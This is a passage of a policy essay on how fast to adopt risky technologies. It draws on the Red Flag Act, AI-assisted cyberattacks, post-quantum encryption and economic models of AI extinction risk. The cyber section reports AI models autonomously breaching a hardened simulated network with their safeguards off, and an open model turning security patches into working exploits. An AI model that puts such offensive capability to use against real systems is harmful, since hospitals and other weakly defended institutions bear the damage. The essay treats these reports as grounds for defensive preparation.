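The popular account is right about the low speed limit, which mattered more than the flag. Courts applied the rules for steam engines to any vehicle not powered by a horse or a person's legs, even a motor tricycle. In January 1896 a constable in Kent stopped William Arnold for driving an imported Benz at about 8 miles an hour with nobody walking in front. His fines and costs came to more than £4.

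When Parliament decided to allow cars, it had little British experience to guide it. Lord Harris admitted that officials had drafted the bill "in the dark". The bill first set a weight limit of two tons, the Lords raised this to four, and the final Act settled on three. Vehicles below that weight no longer needed a person walking ahead and could travel at up to 14 miles an hour. A.J. Mundella, a former minister, wanted speeds and wheel widths left to regulations that officials could revise as the invention developed. This supports Wildavsky, because the old law had prevented the trials from which Parliament would have learned what to require.

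The law probably did less damage than its critics suggest. British politicians were able to learn from France, where Mundella had watched cars run with "freedom from accident". Historians disagree about how much the law delayed the British car industry, and some put more weight on the industry's engineering habits and small market. Britain had nearly 400,000 vehicles by 1914, according to *The growth of motor traffic* in Traffic in Towns. AEI claims that the law caused more injuries after its repeal, because people weren't used to fast vehicles, but gives no figures.

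Many people died while Britain learned from road accidents. Parliament abolished the speed limit for cars in 1930, then introduced a limit of 30 miles an hour in towns and compulsory driving tests in 1935. About 7,300 people died on British roads in 1934, when there were about 2.4 million vehicles. In 2024 about 1,600 died, with more than 40 million vehicles. It took those 90 years for deaths per vehicle to fall about 80-fold.

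### How much time is there to prepare?

AI may give society much less time. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) against trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce indefinitely. She distinguishes between controlling the best model at any given time and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. The best model stays expensive, so governments can watch the few companies able to build it, but any fixed ability becomes cheap. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

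Toner compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year. Governments would eventually have to watch everyone with a large field, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can train the people who run power and water systems, build the best models' abilities into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. They can also screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment to guard against pandemics. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, or by delaying their spread, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

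The length of the buffer, the time by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones, depends on what one measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag in general ability at four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found a lag of 4.4 months. For cyber abilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag of 6 to 7 months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can't train a model on private questions, so public tests may make open-weight models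 look closer than they are.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Each estimate gives a different date by which open-weight models would match it.

| Source | What it measured | Lag | Expected match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro's general ability | 93 days | July 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Average general ability | 4 months | August 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability | 6–7 months | October to November 2026 |
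| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months | December 2026 to February 2027 |

The cyber estimate is the most relevant to attacks. Suppose a hospital started preparing on the day of the announcement and needed two months to list its computers, three to get funding, and four to replace machines that can no longer receive updates. It would finish in early January 2027, two to three months after open-weight models caught up. If a reliable forecast let it start three months earlier, it would finish in early October, just in time. Delaying the open-weight models by three months would have the same effect.

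### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions act on the first two steps. The hospital could use its time to adapt, which means taking the spread of the ability as given and acting on the other three steps by avoiding dangerous use, defending against it, or remedying its effects.

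In a cyberattack on a hospital, the first harm is the break-in, and the wider effect is that patients go without treatment. Police can help avoid attacks by working with other countries to catch the people responsible. The hospital can defend itself by fixing weaknesses in its software and limiting which staff can open sensitive files. If attackers get in anyway, backup power, spare systems and practised repair plans are remedies that keep patients safe.

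Partial measures can prevent most of the harm when combined. If policing halves the number of attempts, defences stop nine in ten of the rest, and good backups prevent 80% of the remaining damage, the hospital suffers 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%, of the original harm. If AI then made attempts ten times as common but no more likely to succeed, the harm would still be only 10% of the original level.

Society also has to keep revising these measures. Bernardi and colleagues describe a repeating cycle of assessing the risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. Society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI is advancing much faster. They also warn that some damage may be permanent if nobody stops it early.

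### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Cyberattacks increased in the autumn of 2026. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7 a day in the spring. AI probably played a part in many of the October cases, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

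The timing roughly matches when open-weight models should have caught up with Mythos Preview, but the attackers may not have needed a model that good. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. AI seems to have given attackers extra labour more than new skill. The NCSC also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

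Most of that practice is routine. The NCSC's basic standard, Cyber Essentials, requires organisations to use firewalls, change unsafe default settings, control who has access, block malicious software, and install important updates within 14 days. These measures are much older than the latest AI models, so many victims probably knew about them but lacked the time, money or attention to apply them.

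Tests of the newest models are more worrying. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network.

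The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Real defenders might notice an intruder and disconnect the affected machines. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so if open-weight models stay 6 to 7 months behind, they will match it in May or June 2027, and their users will be able to remove the safeguards. Good practice that worked in 2026 may then need active monitoring as well.

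Installing updates promptly may already protect people less than it used to. Epoch AI reported in October that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per release. Software developers will have to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

### Replacing the world's encryption

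The move to quantum-resistant encryption is a slower adaptation that started long before the danger arrived. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that now protects banking, email and most websites. Nobody is known to have built one, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted data today and decrypt it once somebody does.

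The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the deadline for replacing encryption as a sum. An organisation is already late if a quantum computer that can break its current encryption will arrive in fewer than x + y years, where x is how long its data must stay secret and y is how long it needs to switch. A hospital that must protect its records for 20 years and needs 5 years to switch is late if such a computer is less than 25 years away.

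In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public contest to replace encryption that quantum computers could break, and it published the first three standards in 2024. Cryptographers spent years trying to break the candidates, so the contest allowed people to learn from error while preparing for the hazard. In 2022 two researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. The failure did little harm because hardly anyone depended on SIKE yet.

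The two main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding certain points in such a grid seems extremely hard, even for a quantum computer. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice results found by one of its internal models. Three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The fourth describes a new quasi-polynomial-time quantum attack on certain lattice problems.

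That kind of speed-up can be enormous. Suppose a problem of size n used to take 2^n steps and now takes n^(log₂ n). For n = 1,024, the number of steps falls from 2^1,024 to 2^100, which is still too many for any existing computer. These figures illustrate the mathematics and are not estimates for the new attack.

A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue the switch. NIST said on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. American officials urged a faster switch the same week because of unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NCSC confirmed that these discoveries are separate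 from Anthropic's, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

Organisations therefore have a stronger reason to replace the old encryption, but they can be a little less certain that the new encryption is secure. They can partly protect themselves by using both. Several browsers already combine an older method with ML-KEM, so an eavesdropper has to break both. In 2025 NIST also chose a backup for ML-KEM that relies on different mathematics, much as a reactor's engineers might install a backup pump of a different design.

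By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic that the internet company Cloudflare handled used quantum-resistant encryption. This part of the switch was quick because a few companies update the browsers and servers that most people use. Hospital scanners, factory controls and old office systems will take longer, and in 2025 the NCSC advised British organisations to finish switching by 2035, 41 years after Shor's discovery. The encryption case is encouraging, but defenders had decades of warning, whereas they have so far had only months to adapt to AI.

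### When adaptation comes too late

Some harms may leave no chance to adapt. In an earlier essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen asks whether science will one day discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. Whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on what society has already done. For example, a germ that would devastate one population may do little to one already immune. But Nielsen thinks some recipes could be very hard to defend against, no matter what society does, and that the only protection would be not to develop the science behind them. He knows of no such recipe today and admits that his expectation rests largely on intuition, which he thinks physicists and chemists are more likely to share than economists.

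Toner doesn't claim her strategy would always work. It could fail if a new technique suddenly made already public models much better at hacking, or if several threats arrived together. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, because societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than their makers.

Defence can also cost much more than attack. If 10,000 organisations each spent $50,000 on security, the total would be $500 million. An attacker who could try each of them for $168 would spend about $1.7 million. But if the organisations share the same software, its developer might spend $1 million to fix a flaw for all of them, or $100 each. Shared software therefore gives defenders their best chance to keep up, as long as everyone installs the fix.

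Poorer institutions are often the last to adapt. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. The WannaCry attack used that flaw 59 days later and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The trusts had time to install the fix, but many of their computers still lacked it. *Risk and Safety* (Wildavsky and Wildavsky) argues that resilience depends on wealth, knowledge and organisational capacity, which people can redirect to unforeseen problems. By that reasoning, a policy of learning from harm will protect a bank better than a school.

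Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as a normal technology, accept much of this. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as the places most at risk. They want public money to fund AI-assisted security testing there and rewards for experts who report flaws. They also recall that early internet worms briefly gave attackers a huge advantage, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders recovered by improving browsers, operating systems and updates, without restricting who could own a computer.

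Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that relying on restriction is itself dangerous. A government that depends on a single chokepoint may neglect its other defences, and one discovery that makes training cheaper could then expose society to the whole hazard at once. Spending on hospital security would still be useful if the restriction failed. This is a good argument for spending on defence now, but not a good one against short delays, which they concede might help.

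Their explanation for the lack of spending is that resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together, which they think the American government does badly, while a president can restrict a few companies by order. This is less reassuring, because hospitals with only six months to prepare can't wait for the government to get better at it.

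## How fast should a technology with a catastrophic risk be adopted?

Slower adoption would give hospitals more time to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, but it would also delay any treatments that AI helps to discover. Economists usually compare such choices by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning $500 has an expected value of $5, so buying it for $6 would lose $1 on average.

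A decision about how fast to adopt AI should take into account the harms it already causes as well as those it might cause later. Nicholas Carlini's *Are large language models worth it?* (2025) compares AI with a coal power station. People nearby complain about soot, and people far away worry about the climate. Both harms are real, so neither group has a reason to dismiss the other. Carlini works at Anthropic and admits to a financial interest in the answer.

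### When is it worth waiting?

A simple expected value can mislead when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies this problem for the development of wild land, and its reasoning also applies to technology.

Suppose using a new technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case using it in the second period also causes a loss of 150. The value of each adoption policy depends on what society can learn about the danger and whether it can stop using the technology.

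| Policy | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt irrevocably | 10 | 10 − (0.1 × 150) = −5 | 5 |
| Wait, and learn the truth meanwhile | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt, learn the truth, and stop if it is dangerous | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 19 |

If society waits and learns nothing, using the technology in the second period would lose 5 on average, so society never starts.

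Waiting is worth 4 more than irrevocable adoption if society learns in the meantime whether the technology is safe. Society gives up 10 in the first period but avoids a 10% chance of a net loss of 140, which is an expected loss of 14. The second-period benefits of a safe technology don't affect this comparison, because society gets them either way. A company's promise of huge later benefits from safe AI is therefore not a reason to skip the wait.

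The prospect of learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 9. Economists call this difference quasi-option value, or simply option value. It doesn't always make waiting the best choice, as *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out. If the technology earned 15 in the first period, irrevocable adoption would yield 10 and beat waiting. Option value also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, according to *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997), so even someone who cares only about the average outcome should sometimes wait.

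Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that can happen without development from learning that requires it. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without felling the forest, but an oil company has to drill to learn how much oil is under the seabed. AI involves both kinds. Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, but no laboratory test can show everything that millions of people will do with it. If only use can reveal the danger, society faces the Collingridge dilemma, and even irrevocable adoption is better than waiting.

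A limited trial can help. Suppose a tenth of the economy adopts the technology irrevocably, and this is enough to reveal whether it is dangerous. The trial yields 1 in the first period, general use of a safe technology adds an expected 9 in the second, and the chance of being stuck with a dangerous one subtracts 1.4. The total is 8.6, nearly as good as learning the truth without risk. This works only if a smaller trial does less harm, which is probably true of a faulty diagnostic program in a tenth of hospitals but not of a model that thieves could copy and publish.

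Being able to stop is worth even more. Reversible adoption yields 19, 10 more than waiting and 14 more than irrevocable adoption. On these numbers, society should be willing to give up a lot to keep adoption reversible. With AI, this could mean keeping the most capable models on servers where companies can withdraw them, and keeping enough trained staff to run a hospital without AI. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* applies the idea to governments and argues that they should build up their ability to respond before the risks are clear.

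The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguishes two meanings of "irreversible" that are more useful than the trivial sense in which every loss is irreversible because nobody can go back in time. One is a loss of flexibility, which option value measures, and the other is the loss of something irreplaceable, such as a species. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses.

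### How much risk of extinction is growth worth?

The two-period example counts gains and losses in the same units, but extinction is harder to compare with higher incomes. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones compares the two using a simple model in which each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it, then stops and keeps the higher consumption for good.

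Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and u(c) the wellbeing, or utility, a person gets from consumption c. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones counts extinction as zero utility, so society should maximise e^(−δT) × u(c).

One more year of AI adds g × c × u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. It also brings a chance δ of losing all of u(c). Using AI for another year is therefore worthwhile as long as

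u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) < g ÷ δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American, because economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. The right side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Society should therefore use AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

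How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold. At 10% growth a year that takes 40 years, and a 1% annual risk of extinction over that period adds up to 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

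If relative risk aversion is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the one before. Utility is 7 − 1/c, and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. Growth of 57% takes only about 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk of extinction. These results match those Jones reports.

| Relative risk aversion | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplies by | Risk of extinction |
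|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The gap is so large because logarithmic utility has no upper limit, whereas a relative risk aversion of 2 caps utility at 7. People today already have a utility of 6, so even infinite wealth could make them only a sixth better off, and staying alive matters much more than getting richer.

The results are also very sensitive to the yearly risk. Raising it from 1% to 2% lowers the right side to 5, which is already below 6, so the answer changes from using AI for 40 years to never starting. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and nobody can measure the difference between them.

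The answer also depends on whose consumption the model uses. With a relative risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption. That person would want to use AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk of extinction. Jones notes that poorer people may be more willing to take such gambles, but extinction would affect everyone.

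AI might also lengthen lives. In a second model, Jones assumes that society faces the whole risk at once when it adopts AI, and that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI. With a relative risk aversion of 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. If AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk rises to 29%.

Most of this increase comes from the longer lives. The model discounts each future year by 1%, so with a 1% death rate a person's future is worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years of wellbeing. With a 0.5% death rate, it is worth 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67. Risking the 50 years to gain 67 is therefore worthwhile if the chance of losing everything is below 25%. Unlike the value of extra wealth, the value of extra years of life has no upper limit.

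The model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. This seems hard to accept, because if 10% of the population died, the survivors could rebuild and have children, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. Jones recognises that many people would consider extinction worse, which would justify more caution. The model also leaves out the possibility of delaying AI while researchers make it safer.

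Tom Houlden's post *The AI Dilemma* extends the model to such pauses and shows how easily a coding error can distort the calculations. The original code missed better solutions, and in the corrected version, pausing was sometimes best.

### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

Jones treats the economy as a single unit, but some industries could adopt AI before others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly a new technology should spread across industries while society learns whether it is dangerous. In their model, the new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, but the new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses. If this "disaster" happens, some of the industries that adopted it can't switch back to the old technology.

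Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will ever happen. Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with that chance at 20% and assumes that a disaster, if it happens, takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The industries that could do the least damage should adopt the technology first, and the others should follow at an increasing pace.

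Surprisingly, the best plan adopts the new technology more slowly when that technology grows faster. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach every industry. If the new one grows by 3.8%, the plan takes almost 60.

One reason is that a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. The other is that delay loses a smaller share of the technology's total future output when growth is fast. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future by 4% a year, so that total is worth the technology's current yearly output divided by (0.04 − its growth rate). This comes to 71 years' worth at 2.6% growth and 500 years' worth at 3.8%. Losing one year's worth therefore removes 1/71 of the total at the lower growth rate and 1/500 at the higher one, while the loss from permanent damage is seven times as large at the higher rate.

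The result reverses if the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces. Faster growth then justifies faster adoption, because society would eventually want the technology even after a disaster. When the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large makes it best to wait longer.

In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A single tax on AI use would slow adoption in every industry, but the industries most eager to adopt would still go first. A temporary ban in the most harmful industries can correct the order, and combining the ban with a tax works better than either alone. Acemoglu and Lensman see this as support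 for rules like the EU's, which depend on how risky a use is.

Sector limits make the most sense when the harm happens in the sector that uses the technology. A government can keep AI from deciding court cases until the AI is more reliable. But a ban on AI in courts would not stop a criminal from attacking a court's computers with a model sold for another purpose.

The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. The model assumes that society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology, which favours waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people how to use the technology safely, and that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse. Their calculation works only if growth stays below the 4% discount rate. At the 10% growth that Jones considers, the total benefits would be infinite.

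Using another model, the economist Joshua Gans concludes instead that liability after harm often works better than restrictions beforehand. That is plausible for harms a company can pay for, but not for extinction.

### The precautionary principle

These models need probabilities, but governments often have to act before anyone can supply them. Many environmental treaties and laws therefore rely on the precautionary principle, which has a weak form and a strong one. Under the weak form, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the strong form, which environmentalists set out in a statement at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998, whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity bears the burden of proof, as in the reactor model.

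Sunstein finds the weak form of the precautionary principle sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). He objects to the strong form because inaction also carries risk, an argument he sets out at length in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). A principle that forbids every risky step would forbid building a nuclear reactor, because it might melt down, and closing one, because a coal plant might replace it. It would also forbid a hospital from using an AI model that might make mistakes, and from withholding it if patients might die without it.

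Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems helpful only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, so a death caused by a new machine upsets them more than a death the machine could have prevented. They also tend to think of nature as benign, and to focus on one danger without considering the side effects of avoiding it.

This is a strong objection to using the principle for ordinary hazards. One reply is to reserve it for catastrophes, as Sunstein (2006) proposes in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. People sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophe adds to expected losses. Politicians also delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only much later.

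The third reason for this narrower principle is the difference between risk and uncertainty. A gambler who rolls a die faces risk, because the odds are known. Under uncertainty, no one can calculate an expected value because the odds are unknown, and it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

For AI, the narrower principle favours caution if the worst result of delay is some years of slower growth and the worst result of haste is extinction. It gives no clear answer if delay could also be catastrophic, for example because AI would have stopped a pandemic. The principle also needs some minimum standard of plausibility, because otherwise anyone could block a technology by imagining a disaster.

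### Should humanity bet everything?

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander used a gambling analogy to explain why he favours nuclear power but fears AI. He accepted that opposition to reactors had done great harm by keeping people dependent on dirtier fuels. He thought that most new technologies are good bets, but that even a gambler with excellent odds should not stake everything.

In 1956 the American scientist John Kelly worked out how much a gambler should stake when the odds are favorable. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and heads doubles the stake while tails loses it. Someone who bets everything on each of ten flips ends up with about six times the original money on average, but only because of a 0.6% chance of winning all ten. The other 99.4% of the time, the gambler ends up broke. Under Kelly's formula, the gambler stakes 20% of the money on each flip, which lets it grow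 steadily over a long series of flips.

Alexander argues that a reactor failure destroys only part of what humanity has. Chernobyl ruined a region, but engineers elsewhere could learn from it and carry on. An AI that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from the mistake, so building an AI that might do this risks everything, even if the odds are good.

The comparison shows how a series of individually attractive gambles can end in ruin, but the mathematics supports Alexander's conclusion less than it seems to. Kelly's formula maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Kelly's gambler refuses any bet that might lose everything. Jones also uses a logarithm, but he gives extinction a value of zero, so a one in three risk of it is acceptable in his model. The disagreement is therefore about how bad extinction is, which gambling theory can't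 settle.

A rule against any chance of extinction would be as paralysing as the strong precautionary principle, because abandoning AI might carry some chance of extinction too. So people still have to judge whether the risk from AI is large enough to matter. Opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s also believed they were preventing a catastrophe. Alexander is right to treat AI and nuclear power differently if extinction from AI is a serious possibility, but his argument doesn't show that it is.

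Kelly's gambler can also divide the money into many small stakes. AI companies do something similar when they release slightly more capable models one after another. Gradual release protects people only if a dangerous fault becomes apparent in a model still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

### What nobody can measure

All of these arguments depend on the chance that AI will cause extinction, which no one can measure. Nielsen gives three reasons why a convincing argument for the danger is also hard to make. First, if people can already describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence. Second, a very persuasive warning would lead people to prevent the disaster. Third, anyone who knew of a practical route would have good reason not to publish it. Nielsen still thinks the danger is real, but these reasons also make his view hard to test.

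Other inputs are uncertain because they concern a future economy. AI has never raised consumption by 10% a year or halved the death rate, and nobody knows how many industries could go back to their old methods after relying on AI for ten years.

Some of the most important inputs are partly moral judgements. Economists can estimate risk aversion from how people invest or buy insurance, but those choices don't involve the survival of humanity. The weight given to future people matters just as much. Jones considers a case where AI brings infinite wealth and relative risk aversion is 2. Discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does. The increase depends partly on the birth rate staying the same, so that longer lives keep adding to the population.

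Researchers can learn more about two of the inputs: how much testing reveals before release, and how easily people can stop using AI afterwards. For example, a hospital could switch off its AI tools for a day to see whether its staff can still treat patients. This would show how reversible the hospital's adoption is, even if people disagree about the chance of extinction.
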